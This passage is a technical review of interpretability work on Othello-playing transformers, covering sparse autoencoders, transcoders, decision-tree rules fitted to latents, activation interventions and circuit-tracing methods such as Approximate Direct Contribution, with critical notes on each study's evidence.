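Another reason to doubt that SAEs have latents for rule violations is that they learn from ordinary games, in which every move is legal. A latent that fired only after an illegal move would never be active during training, so it would not help to reconstruct anything. A violation is more likely to show up as an unusual combination of latents that normally represent something else, such as the contents of squares or the latest move. Checking this would take a search like Huben's that scores each latent separately on each class of violation.

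## Fitting game rules to latents and testing them by intervention

Coverage, board reconstruction and Huben's count all start from a list of board properties and search the dictionary for matches. They miss any latent that tracks something outside the list, even if a simple rule describes it exactly. In a 2026 UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhiyuan Zhang instead started from the latents and looked for a rule that predicts when each one is active. Zhang then edited a few latents to test whether the model's predictions changed as the rules imply. Nearly exact rules were common in the first layer and rare in the last.

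### Dictionaries trained on the model's predictions

Zhang trained a small Othello-GPT on about 5.7 million games of random legal play on a 6×6 board. The model has 6 layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Its legal-move accuracy is 99.62%, measured as the share of its top $k$ predictions that are legal at a position with $k$ legal moves.

Each layer has two dictionaries of 8,192 latents. One is an SAE on the residual stream after the layer, and the other is a transcoder that takes the place of the layer's MLP. Both use JumpReLU, which gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

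$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the encoder's output for latent $i$. The number of active latents can therefore vary, from about 15 in simple positions to about 40 in complicated ones. Zhang had tried TopK first, but its fixed number of active latents made them much harder to interpret.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next move}} + \lambda L_0 .$$

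Zhang inserts the dictionary's output into the frozen model and trains the dictionary so that the model predicts the next move well, with no reconstruction error term in the loss. With any one of the twelve dictionaries in place, legal-move accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original model's.

Some of the latents that Zhang could not explain may reflect the dictionary's own way of finding legal moves. Zhang concludes that if a latent has no clear rule, the reason must lie in how the model represents the game, since the dictionaries lose almost nothing. But many sets of latents can evidently produce the same predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 small to match only the model's output. The activations in later layers then differed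 from the original ones much more than with ordinary SAEs, and two runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Adding a penalty for changing the later activations largely solved both problems, but Zhang's loss has no such term.

The accuracy measure also allows substantial probability on illegal moves. One of Zhang's experiments uses a position after three moves, where White has exactly two legal moves. In the baseline run, about 25% of the probability went to illegal moves, including nearly 20% to a square that already held a disc. The two legal moves still ranked highest, so this position counts as 100% accurate. A dictionary could therefore shift a fair amount of probability without changing the score.

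### Fitting a rule to each latent

The rules use about 700 yes/no descriptors of the game. Some give the contents of a square, both as black or white and as mine or theirs. Others record which discs the last move flipped, which squares players have already used, and where each of the last six moves was played. The rest summarise the position, for example by the number of discs, the number of legal moves or whether the corners are full.

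For each latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree, which uses a series of these yes/no questions to predict whether the latent is on. Each answer determines the next question, up to a maximum of ten in a row. Zhang kept the shallowest tree that reached an F1 of 0.99 on held-out examples, or the highest-scoring one if none did. Most trees above 0.99 needed four questions or fewer. A tree with ten levels can have up to 1,024 endpoints, so a high score alone doesn't mean a person could read the rule.

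The scores probably overstate how well the rules would do over whole games. Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a latent was on and where it was off, and the held-out examples seem to come from the same balanced sample. In real games, a working transcoder latent in layer 0 is on at only about 2.5% of positions. A rule that correctly predicted 99% of the positions where the latent is on, and was wrong at 1% of the positions where the latent is off, would have an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample. If the latent were on at 2.5% of positions, 2.48% of all positions would be correct detections and 0.98% would be false alarms, so precision would drop to 0.72 and F1 to 0.83.

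Zhang also didn't fit trees to latents from an untrained model. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates why that comparison matters. A latent for "nobody has played on this square" needs only the move list, which an untrained network also receives.

### How many latents have a simple rule

The table shows the percentage of latents whose tree exceeds an F1 of 0.99 or 0.90, and the average number of latents active at once ($L_0$).

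| Layer | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 | SAE, $L_0$ | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Transcoder, $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 | 50.2 | 29.7 | 58.1 | 84.9 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 28.2 | 61.1 | 45.4 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 63.8 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 67.5 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 63.5 | 24.0 | 4.9 | 48.7 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 22.9 | 4.1 | 57.6 | 29.9 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 43.3 | 256.1 | 1.8 | 70.8 | 227.9 |

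The shares fall steadily only at the stricter cutoff. At 0.90, the SAE's share rises until the middle layers and then falls, and the transcoder's share is higher in layer 5 than in layers 2 to 4. Zhang warns that most of the moderately good fits in layer 5 come from deep trees that people can't really understand. So the main trend is that short, nearly exact rules become rarer.

The layer 5 dictionaries are hardly sparse. Each has more than 220 latents active at once, although the activations have only 128 dimensions. Zhang couldn't correct this by raising $\lambda$, because the thresholds receive gradients only from the sparsity penalty, and the optimiser rescales those gradients, which cancels almost all of the effect of $\lambda$. Layer 5 also has far more latents in use, so the 6.8% of its SAE latents with an F1 above 0.99 amount to 280, compared with 221 in layer 0. From layer 0 to layer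 4, however, the number of such latents falls along with the percentage, from 221 to 47 for the SAE and from 150 to 22 for the transcoder.

Many of the latents without good rules in the middle layers may not matter much. Zhang kept removing the least active transcoder latents as long as legal-move accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. In layer 3, 301 of the 1,422 working latents were enough, and 86% of them had a tree with an F1 above 0.90, compared with 49% of all the latents tested in that layer. Among the latents that remain, the share above the stricter cutoff of 0.99 still falls, from 150 of 291 in layer 0 to 2 of 800 in layer 5.

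### What the rules describe

Zhang numbers the squares of the 6×6 board from 0 to 35, row by row. These are some of the latents that Zhang describes.

| Dictionary | Layer | The latent is active when | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0 | nobody has played on square 8 | 1.000 |
| SAE | 1 | nobody has played on square 16 or square 17 | 0.994 |
| SAE | 2 | nobody has played on square 16 | 1.000 |
| SAE | 3 | nobody has played on square 27 | 1.000 |
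| Transcoder | 1 | there are at least 28 discs and fewer than 3 legal moves | 0.959 |
| Transcoder | 2 | all four corners and three of the edges are full | 0.993 |
| Transcoder | 4 | square 8 is theirs | 0.959 |

Outside the four centre squares, "nobody has played on square 16" means the same as "square 16 is empty". All four SAE examples are therefore latents for empty squares, like Huben's first nine. The endgame latent in layer 1 changes more gradually. In one game, its activation grew from 0.9 after move 27 to 11.0 after move 32. The latent for full corners and edges has 29 duplicates in the same dictionary, so there can be many more latents with good rules than different facts they represent.

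"Square 8 is theirs" requires tracking flips, but its rule needs only one question. Such simple rules are rare in layer 4, where 74% of the interpretable transcoder latents need trees of 5 to 10 levels. Zhang doesn't count how many of the 36 squares have a latent for each state the square can be in, so we can't convert these results into a number of recovered board properties or compare them directly with Huben's 33 of 180.

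### Latents without a good rule

A poor fit could mean that the right rule is too complicated for one tree, or that the descriptors leave out what the latent responds to. To distinguish these cases, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. Forests can use the descriptors in more complicated ways, but people can't read the resulting rule. Zhang sorted the latents by whether the tree, the forest or both exceeded an F1 of 0.90.

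| Above 0.90 | SAE latents | Transcoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Forest only | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree only | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Neither | 20.0% | 13.1% |

One transcoder latent in layer 4 scored 0.889 with a tree and 1.000 with a forest, because its rule combines at least four descriptors. Another improved only from 0.818 to 0.863. Zhang believes that latents like the second, which make up 13% to 20% of the total, lack an adequate descriptor, and concludes that better descriptors would help more than stronger classifiers.

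The exact shares are doubtful. The first row can't be larger than the share of latents whose tree exceeds 0.90, but that share is only 49.8% for SAEs and 66.7% for transcoders according to the counts for individual layers. Zhang doesn't explain the discrepancy, which also affects the claim that SAE latents are simpler than transcoder latents in layers 0 to 4. In the forest comparison, 85.4% of SAE latents and 68.5% of transcoder latents in those layers are simple. In the layer counts, 59% of the SAE latents and 62% of the transcoder latents exceed 0.90, although more of the SAE latents exceed 0.99 (24%, compared with 13% for transcoders).

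The descriptors include the number of legal moves and summaries of where those moves are, but Zhang doesn't list one for whether a particular square is a legal move, which is a likely gap. He et al. found latents for this in the last MLP of their model. Without such a descriptor, a tree would have to represent legality using the contents of squares, and even a corner of a 6×6 board has 12 possible flanking patterns, four in each of three directions. Adding one "legal" descriptor for each of the 32 playable squares would test how many late latents are really complicated.

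### Comparing latents with probes, layer by layer

Latents with nearly exact rules become rarer across the layers, while Zhang's linear probes mostly become more accurate. Their accuracy at classifying squares as mine, theirs or empty rises from 79.0% in layer 0 to 98.0% in layer 4, then drops slightly to 96.8% in layer 5. In the full-size model, Cao and colleagues found almost no change over the last three layers.

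The two trends are compatible, because a probe can add up many latents that individually follow no simple rule. The fall in simple rules may also be specific to Zhang's dictionaries or model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that decision trees fitted to raw neurons in the original Othello-GPT worked best in layers 5 and 6 of 8.

Du and colleagues compared SAEs with probes layer by layer in January 2025 and concluded that SAEs give "more robust, disentangled insights". Their evidence is two sets of heat maps of the board. The SAE maps plot how often each square appears among the best latents. The probe maps plot, for each square, the number of MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's "mine" direction for that square. The SAE maps show clear shapes, while the probe maps are more diffuse.

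One of these maps describes latents of the residual stream and the other describes MLP neurons, and they use different scores and partly different properties. The probes have a direction for every square, and Du and colleagues agree that the probes classify individual squares well. A dictionary with one excellent latent per square would also produce an even map. Clear shapes in a map show that the best latents favour some squares over others, which could equally be a sign of poor coverage.

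One could test whether SAEs disentangle squares better than probes by taking the best latent and the probe direction for the same square and measuring how strongly each also responds to other squares. Du and colleagues do not report such a score. When Baldwin used a probe direction to edit A1, B2 also changed, but nobody has shown that editing a latent for A1 would avoid this.

Du et al. see a progression in the SAE maps from the shape of the board to the changing centre. That progression is also uncertain, because central squares fill early and the score includes latents for empty squares. Scoring latents on whether the last move flipped a given disc would test it directly. He et al. found latents for moves with particular flips in the first layer of their smaller model, which doesn't fit a simple progression from fixed to changing features.

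Another problem is that the labels for stable discs ignore colour. A corner can protect its owner's other discs, as British Othello explains. But if White owns the corner H8, Black has a disc on G8, and F8 is empty, the label for G8 is "stable" even though White can play F8 and flip it.

Du and colleagues see the ability to follow a latent through the layers as another advantage of SAEs. For example, latent 349 in their layer 4 (they count from 1) matches the stability labels of 26 squares, and the latents numbered 349 in layers 5 and 6 match those of 13 and 9 squares. But each layer has its own SAE, so the same number doesn't guarantee the same latent. The repetition is too regular to be chance and may come from starting the SAEs with the same random weights. Comparing the latents' directions or activations across layers would show whether they correspond. On the project page, Du and colleagues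 call the study their first attempt at this kind of research.

### Six interventions in one game

A rule can predict a latent perfectly even if the model never uses that latent. Zhang therefore changed latent activations while the model ran and measured the probability of particular next moves. Where possible, Zhang chose moves that are illegal in the real position but would be legal if the edited fact were true. The table shows one main result for each experiment, with probabilities in per cent.

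| Dictionary, layer | Edit | Next move measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, 0 | swap "last move was 32" with "last move was 18" | 17 | 0.05 | 14.1 |
| Transcoder, 4 | switch off nine latents for "square 8 is theirs" | 6 | 0.02 | 7.37 |
| Transcoder, 0 | switch off "nobody has played on 19" | 19 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| Transcoder, 1 | switch off a latent with an eight-level rule | all legal moves | 75.1 | 91.4 |
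| SAE, 2 | switch off "nobody has played on 16" | 16 | 9.53 | 0.02 |
| SAE, 4 | switch off ten latents for "square 20 is theirs" | 2, 10, 23 or 32 | 19.98 | 34.06 |

The swap in the first row gives the clearest result. The last move was on square 32, which made squares 23 and 31 legal. As the rules predict, their combined probability fell from 12.7% to 0.2% after the swap, and square 17, which would be legal after a move on 18, gained 14 percentage points.

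The edit of square 8 worked only partly. Replaying the game shows that if the disc on 8 were mine, square 6 would be legal and the player would have eight legal moves. A complete change should therefore give square 6 a probability of about 12.5%, but Zhang measured 7.37%. Squares 2 and 3 should become illegal, but their combined probability fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%. The model seems to have kept much of the information that the disc was theirs. Similar edits in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, possibly because other latents or later layers supplied the same information.

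The latents for unplayed squares also behaved as their rules suggest. The 21.4% in the third row comes from editing a single step of the game. Zhang's summary gives 8.5%, apparently for an edit at every step up to that point. At moves 9 to 13, editing every step kept the probability of square 19 below 0.11%. Switching off the SAE latent for square 16 cut the probability of playing there by more than 90% at all 14 steps where the move was legal, and by 11.3 percentage points on average.

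The other two experiments are harder to interpret. Switching off the latent with the eight-level rule improved the predictions, mostly by reducing the probability of an occupied square from 19.58% to 6.20%. This shows that the latent affects the output, but the rule doesn't predict that change, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the rule is right. In the last experiment, the four moves should have been illegal before the edit, yet they already had a combined probability of 19.98%. Either the model was unusually wrong in that position or some of the moves were legal. Related edits started from lower baselines, with increases from 1.06% to 21.76% for square 14 and from 1.49% to 4.86% for square 8.

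Zhang gives control results for only two experiments. In the transcoder experiment on square 8, switching off an unrelated latent left the probability of square 6 at 0.02%. In the SAE experiment on square 20, the control gave a probability of 20.37%, close to the baseline of 19.98%. The transcoder control changed one latent, whereas the real edit changed nine. Switching off nine unrelated latents with similar total activation would better test whether the effect depends on which latents Zhang chose.

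All six experiments use the same 32-move game. They show that some latents can influence the predictions as their rules imply, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is on average. Zhang picked the latents and the moments by hand, and a latent with a good rule might do nothing in another game where the model has the same information elsewhere. Zhang acknowledges the narrow coverage and explains that large tests are difficult because each latent is active in only a small share of games.

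*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports a larger test on raw neurons, with edits for all 60 playable squares over a 500-game test set. Each edit switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal, and a control measured the effect when a different pattern made the same square legal. The probability of the legal move dropped by an average of 5.7 points in the target cases and 3.1 points in the controls. This contrast is much smaller than in Zhang's best examples, and applying the same procedure to latents would show how typical those examples are.

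## Tracing circuits between latents

Zhang's edits show that some latents affect the model's predictions, but they don't show how the model computes those latents from the moves. To find out, researchers trace circuits by identifying the earlier latents that activate a later one and the connections between them. He et al. did this in 2024 for their own small Othello-GPT.

Researchers usually find circuits by patching, which means changing one component's activation, rerunning the rest of the model and measuring the effect. This takes a separate run for every component, and He and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 latents are active in each residual stream of their model. The changed activation may also be unlike anything the model produces in a real game, and later components sometimes compensate for the change and hide its effect. He and colleagues therefore developed a "patch-free" method,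 which runs the model on an unedited game and splits the resulting activations into contributions from earlier latents.

### Splitting the residual stream

The residual stream is the sum of the move's embedding (the vector that represents the move at the start) and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. With a separate dictionary for each output, the whole stream becomes a sum of latents,

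$$x \approx \sum_k c_k d_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is the activation of latent $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction.

SAEs trained on the residual stream, like those of Huben and Karvonen's group, are less convenient for tracing. An SAE before a layer and an SAE after it have different dictionaries, so comparing their active latents doesn't directly show what the layer added. A single dictionary for all depths would avoid this, but it would have to fit activations whose distribution changes from layer to layer. Another option is to decompose the hidden neurons inside each MLP, but He et al. estimate that this would take 4 to 16 times as many parameters, and some of the learned directions might have no effect on the MLP's output.

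LayerNorm still prevents an exact split between latents. Before a layer reads the residual stream, LayerNorm divides it by its standard deviation, which depends on all the latents together. He et al. treat the standard deviation as a constant. This leaves the activations unchanged but ignores that removing one latent would also rescale the others.

### Attention outputs and the local board

An attention head copies information from earlier moves to the current one. It computes a weight for each earlier position, then applies the same matrices to whatever it reads there. If we take the weights as given, the rest is linear. Let $A^h_{ij}$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it computes its output at position $i$, and let $e_Y$ be the encoder direction of a latent $Y$ in the dictionary for this attention layer. The contribution of an earlier latent $k$ at position $j$ to $Y$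 is then

$$A^h_{ij}\; c_{k,j}\; e_Y^\top W_O^h W_V^h d_k ,$$

where $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the matrices through which the head reads and writes. Suppose the head gives a move a weight of 0.5, the earlier latent has an activation of 4 there, and the product of the directions and matrices is 0.3. The contribution is 0.6. Adding the contributions from all heads, positions and latents gives the activation of $Y$ before its ReLU, apart from constant offsets and reconstruction errors.

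He and colleagues applied this to L2A474 (latent 474 of the attention in layer 2), the most active latent in its dictionary at one position in a randomly chosen game. White had just played move 8 on b-4 and flipped a black disc on c-3. L2A474 represents the contents of six squares near that move. Its three largest contributors are latents in the layer 1 MLP, each at a different move.

| Position | Earlier latent | What it represents | Main head |
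|---|---|---|---|
| After move 6, by White | L1M179 | d-2 is white | 5 |
| After move 7, by Black | L1M755 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are black | 2 |
| After move 8, by White | L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are white | 5 |

The two heads perform different operations because the model stores whose disc it is, not its colour. He and colleagues label discs from the point of view of the player who has just moved. A white disc therefore has the same label after moves 6 and 8, so head 5 can copy the label unchanged. A black disc belongs to the player who has just moved after move 7 but to the other player after move 8, so head 2 has to swap the label. One head couldn't do both, because it applies the same matrices to every input. In each of the three cases, the main head supplies 105% to 113% of the total contribution. Its share exceeds 100% because the other heads' contributions, which are all close to zero, add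 up to a negative number.

This circuit also shows how the model can track the board without replaying the game. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) points out that a transformer with $L$ layers can perform only about $2L$ sequential steps, which is 12 for this model, although a game can last 60 moves. L2A474 avoids this limit by reusing parts of the board that the model has already worked out at earlier positions. But move 8 is early in the game. Later, a disc may have flipped several times, each flip depending on earlier ones, and He and colleagues do not trace such a case.

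Reusing earlier boards can also bring back outdated information. After move 7, c-3 was still black, so a head that copies from that position could contribute the old colour, which L1M379 has to outweigh with the new one. He et al. suspect that the model makes some of its mistakes when this correction is too weak, but they did not test this.

The three contributors in the table account for only a small part of L2A474's activation. Most of the rest comes from other latents with much the same meaning. Leaving out dropout didn't prevent this redundancy. The diagram of three latents therefore summarizes a much larger set of connections. How well it does so depends on the labels of the many smaller contributors, which He and colleagues don't list.

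### Attention scores and the opponent's moves

The first circuit takes the attention weights as given. To explain where a head looks, He and colleagues split the score that it computes for each pair of positions. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as the head's query and key matrices, the score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j \approx \sum_k \sum_l c_{k,i}\, c_{l,j}\; d_k^\top W_Q W_K^\top d_l .$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of latents, one at the current position and one at the position the head may attend to. A pair contributes only when both latents are active, and its contribution can be positive or negative.

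Across games, head 0 in layer 1 attends mainly to the opponent's moves. He and colleagues examined its attention score from token 14, a black move, to token 13, a white one. At token 13, the main contributors were the position embedding (the vector that encodes a move's place in the game) and two latents from layer 0, L0M847 and L0A659, all of which indicate a white move. At token 14, they were the position embedding and L0A195, which both indicate a black move. The head therefore combines information that the current move is black with information that the earlier move was white.

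The position embedding identifies the player only while turns alternate. After a player forfeits a turn, the same position number can belong to the other colour. The layer 0 latents might correct for this, or they might only repeat the position information. Running the same decomposition on games with a forfeit would show which.

A high score doesn't guarantee much attention, because a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose token 13 scores 5. If the other 14 available tokens score 0, token 13 gets 91% of the attention. If the opponent's six earlier moves also score 5, token 13 gets only 14%. The decomposition explains each score separately, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain the scores' relative strength. It can show why the head attends more to white moves than to black ones, but not fully why it attends more to one white move than to another.

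### Approximate Direct Contribution

MLPs are harder to split because each hidden neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input. For common choices such as ReLU and GELU, this function has the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ works as a gate. With ReLU, the gate is 1 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues keep every gate at the value it had in the actual game and split only the other factor. They call the result the Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC) of latent $k$ to latent $Y$:

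$$\mathrm{ADC}_k = e_Y^\top W_{\text{out}}\big( W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x) \big).$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's input and output matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron.

This example has two ReLU neurons and two earlier latents, A and B. The last row shows how strongly each neuron's output affects $Y$ through $W_{\text{out}}$ and the encoder.

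| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input from A | 2 | −3 |
| Input from B | 1 | 1 |
| Total input | 3 | −2 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 3 | 0 |
| Weight for $Y$ | 1 | −1 |

The activation of $Y$ is 3. Only neuron 1 has an open gate, so the ADC is 2 for A and 1 for B, which add up to 3. If we remove B, the activation drops by 1, which matches B's ADC. If we remove A, both neurons receive an input of 1 from B and their outputs cancel. The activation then drops to 0, so A's effect is 3, although its ADC is 2.

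A raises $Y$ both by driving neuron 1 and by keeping neuron 2 off. ADC misses the second effect because the closed gate multiplies A's input to neuron 2 by zero. He et al. argue that this limitation is usually tolerable. Suppressing neurons that lower a latent's activation can raise it only up to a level set by constant offsets, so a strongly active latent normally needs other latents that raise it directly.

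### How the model detects a flipped disc

L1M379 raises a question that the first circuit left open. By the end of layer 1, the model already represents c-3 as white, although Black placed that disc one move earlier. Detecting the flip requires information about three squares in a line: the new white disc on b-4, the black disc on c-3 and the white disc on d-2. (One of the study's diagrams labels them b-3, c-2 and d-1, apparently because it numbers the columns from 0.)

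The three latents with the largest ADC for L1M379 all come from the attention in layer 0. They retrieve the discs placed at moves 6, 7 and 8, which are the three discs on this line. He et al. conclude that the attention supplies each disc's position and owner, and that the MLP then acts as an "and" gate, which switches on only if all three conditions hold.

The contributions fit an "and" gate but don't prove there is one. Suppose three latents have activations $a$, $b$ and $c$, all equal to 1. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$ needs all three, while one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c)$ responds to any of them. ADC assigns each latent a contribution of 1 in both cases. To distinguish them, one could remove the latent for one move, or find similar boards where one of the three discs is missing, and check whether L1M379 switches off.

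It is also uncertain how the circuit identifies each disc's owner. Head 7 in layer 0 contributes to all three latents, and head 6 also contributes to one of them, L0A629. He et al. take this as strong evidence that particular heads supply the colour. Different heads handle the two players' moves in the circuit for L2A474, but in the circuit with these three latents, head 7 contributes for both players, so the heads alone don't determine who owns each disc.

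The model might not always need that information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* recounts an earlier finding about a neuron in layer 1 with a similar rule. If a player has just moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on which player's discs are on B4 and C4. It will sometimes be wrong, because a move on A4 can be legal thanks to a different line. Other neurons would then have to correct the result.

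The circuit for L1M379 also accounts for only one way the latent can activate. Anthropic says the latent generally represents that c-3 belongs to the player who has just moved, and that the circuit shows how it is computed in a case where c-3 flips. On other boards, that player may have placed the disc on c-3 directly or flipped it along another line. The whole board allows 960 combinations of a move, a direction and a number of discs to flip. He et al. analyzed one, and they explicitly limit their claims to the inputs they studied.

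### Checking the method

For attention outputs and scores, the decomposition should give the same result as direct patching, which removes one latent from a module's input and recomputes only that module. For MLPs the two can differ, so He and colleagues compared them. For each of 10 games, they selected the three most active latents in each of the six MLP dictionaries, 180 in total. They then listed the five most important earlier latents for each one, first according to ADC and then according to direct patching.

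The average overlap between the lists was 0.68, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of five that share four latents score 4/6, or 0.67, so the lists typically shared about four out of five. This supports using ADC to find the main contributors of strongly active latents. It is weaker evidence about the size of each contribution, or about weakly active latents. Direct patching also leaves out effects that pass through intermediate layers, so the comparison doesn't test whether a whole circuit works as described.

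ADC can fail badly on an "or" gate, as in

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

The result is 0 if $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and 1 otherwise. When both are 1, the neuron's input is −1 and its gate is closed, so ADC gives $a$ and $b$ no credit and attributes the whole result to the constant. Patching also has trouble in this case, because removing either one alone leaves the result unchanged. If only $a$ is 1, patching detects its effect, but ADC still gives it no credit.

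He and colleagues suspect that this happened with L4M319, where ADC identified constant offsets in two dictionaries as the main contributors. The problem could be more common for legal moves, because a move is legal if it flanks discs along any one of several lines. None of the three circuits reaches the legal-move latents in the last MLP.

Another weakness is that so many of the dictionaries' latents are active at once. In Anthropic's experience, latents in such dense dictionaries tend to have several meanings at low activations, so their labels may be wrong for the many weak contributions in a circuit. Anthropic suggested repeating the analysis with sparser dictionaries, which might give clearer circuits that predict the effects of removing latents more accurately.

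### Transcoders instead of fixed gates

Three months after the Othello study, some of the same researchers replaced ADC. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained a transcoder to replace each MLP. An earlier latent $u$ then contributes

$$c_u\,(e_f \cdot d_u)$$

to a transcoder latent $f$, where $e_f$ is the encoder direction of $f$. The product in brackets is the same for every input. With ADC, the strength of the connection between two latents depends on which gates happen to be open, so it can change from one board to the next.

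*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar reason for using transcoders. A typical SAE latent combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for. Using a transcoder avoids tracing through these neurons, but the resulting circuit describes the transcoder rather than the original MLP, so it is only as accurate as the transcoder's imitation of that MLP.

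Holding the attention weights fixed, Ge and colleagues can trace a circuit with one forward and one backward pass. During the backward pass, they immediately drop latents with small contributions, so that these no longer affect the scores of earlier latents. They tested the method on circuits in the language model GPT-2 Small, not on Othello, so we don't know whether it would have changed the three Othello circuits.

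### OthelloGPT-small

A later project applied the newer dictionaries to OthelloGPT-small, a model for the 6×6 board with 3 layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and about 600,000 parameters. The model's top prediction is a legal move 99.3% of the time. Its developer trained an SAE for each attention layer and transcoders for each MLP and each LayerNorm, 12 dictionaries in all. Every dictionary recovered at least 94% of the loss. But a path from the moves to the predictions passes through many dictionaries, so their errors could add up.

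The developer wanted a map of the model that didn't depend on any particular game, so the measure of relevance between latents uses only weights. For a transcoder latent $f$ and an earlier latent $u$, it is

$$R(f,u) = e_f \cdot d_u ,$$

with both directions scaled to length 1. For an attention latent, the measure first passes $d_u$ through the head's value matrix and then compares the result with the latent's decoder direction:

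$$R(f,u) = d_f \cdot (W_V d_u).$$

This takes very little computation because it doesn't require collecting activations or running patches. It also leaves out information that He and colleagues include, such as how strongly each latent is active. A latent with a relevance of 0.6 and an activation of 1 contributes less than one with a relevance of 0.2 and an activation of 5. Two latents can have a high relevance even if they are never active in the same game, and the attention version doesn't account for which moves the head attends to. The map therefore shows connections that the model could use. To see which ones matter in play, the developer also checked how often some of the connected latents are active together.

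In the main example, the developer worked backwards from the logit for A1, a corner square, and at most steps kept only the most relevant positive and the most relevant negative latent. The strongest path includes a latent in the MLP of layer 1 that represents the pattern where A1 is empty, A2 is theirs and A3 is mine. This pattern makes A1 a legal move. The latent feeds into another in layer 2 that is active whenever A1 is legal, whichever pattern makes it so.

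The connections into this second latent resemble a decision tree. Its two most relevant positive inputs are the pattern on A1, A2 and A3 and the matching pattern on A1, B1 and C1. Their relevance values are nearly equal, as the board's symmetry would suggest. The two most relevant negative inputs indicate that A1 is already occupied. One level back, the pattern on A1, A2 and A3 is built from three simpler pieces of evidence, and the tree continues like this back to the move embeddings.

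The weights between latents don't depend on which pattern is present on a given board, so the tree shows both sides of an "or", which ADC can miss. But it shows only two of the corner's 12 flanking patterns. The developer pruned the tree heavily to keep it readable, so the other ten may have weaker connections or reach the logit through different latents.

### A latent that lowers the score of a legal move

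Just before the output, the strongest path passes through a latent in the last MLP that is active on boards where A1 is legal, except when the model predicts the final move of the game. Surprisingly, this latent lowers the logit for A1. The developer found similar latents for other squares. Each has a direction whose cosine similarity with the output direction for its square is below −0.95, and when it is active, a move to that square is legal more than half the time.

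The developer suggested that these latents help the model spread its probability evenly when there are many legal moves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Lowering the logits of all legal moves by the same amount would only make illegal moves slightly more likely, without making the legal moves' probabilities more equal.

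An inhibitory latent could help if it activates more strongly when a move's logit is too high. For example, if three lines make A1 legal, their contributions might raise its logit above that of a move with only one line, although both moves are equally likely in random games. A latent that removes the excess would correct this, but it would be unnecessary for the final move, when there is usually no other legal move. Nobody has tested this explanation. One could check whether the latent's activation rises with the number of lines that make A1 legal, then switch it off and see whether the probabilities of legal moves become less even.

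These latents show that scoring latents as detectors can miss their effect on the output. A search like Huben's could count both the inhibitory latent and the general one before it as latents for "A1 is legal". Only tracing their connections to the output shows that one of them suppresses the move. The developer left confirming these connections by editing activations for later work, so the evidence for these circuits is weaker than the evidence for the best of Zhang's edits.

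### Attribution graphs

Circuit tracing in language models has since moved to attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders and traces each step of this replacement model's computation on one prompt. The resulting graph connects the input to the output through latents. No attribution graph of an Othello model appears to have been published yet.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang calls complete circuit tracing an open challenge because a circuit graph is readable only if its latents have clear meanings, and such latents become rare in the model's later layers. A partial graph may still be feasible, since the model kept its accuracy with far fewer latents than the full dictionary contains.

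The closest related work is on chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied Leela Chess Zero and shares some researchers with the Othello study. It used transcoders for the MLPs and a sparse replacement for the attention layers, whose latents also show which squares the information comes from. Three chess players rated how consistently each latent or neuron responds to one thing, from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, and the original neurons averaged 2.05.

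Lin and colleagues measure connections by intervention. They subtract a latent's contribution from the residual stream, run the rest of the model, and record the change in later latents and in the probability of a move. This captures effects that ADC misses, such as when a latent keeps an opposing neuron off, but it brings back the problems of patching that the Othello study was meant to avoid.

One example from Lin and colleagues is close to the analysis of mistakes that He and colleagues had proposed for Othello. White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but Leela gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced this error to latents that give too much weight to defending with the pawn on g2, and they supported this explanation with interventions.

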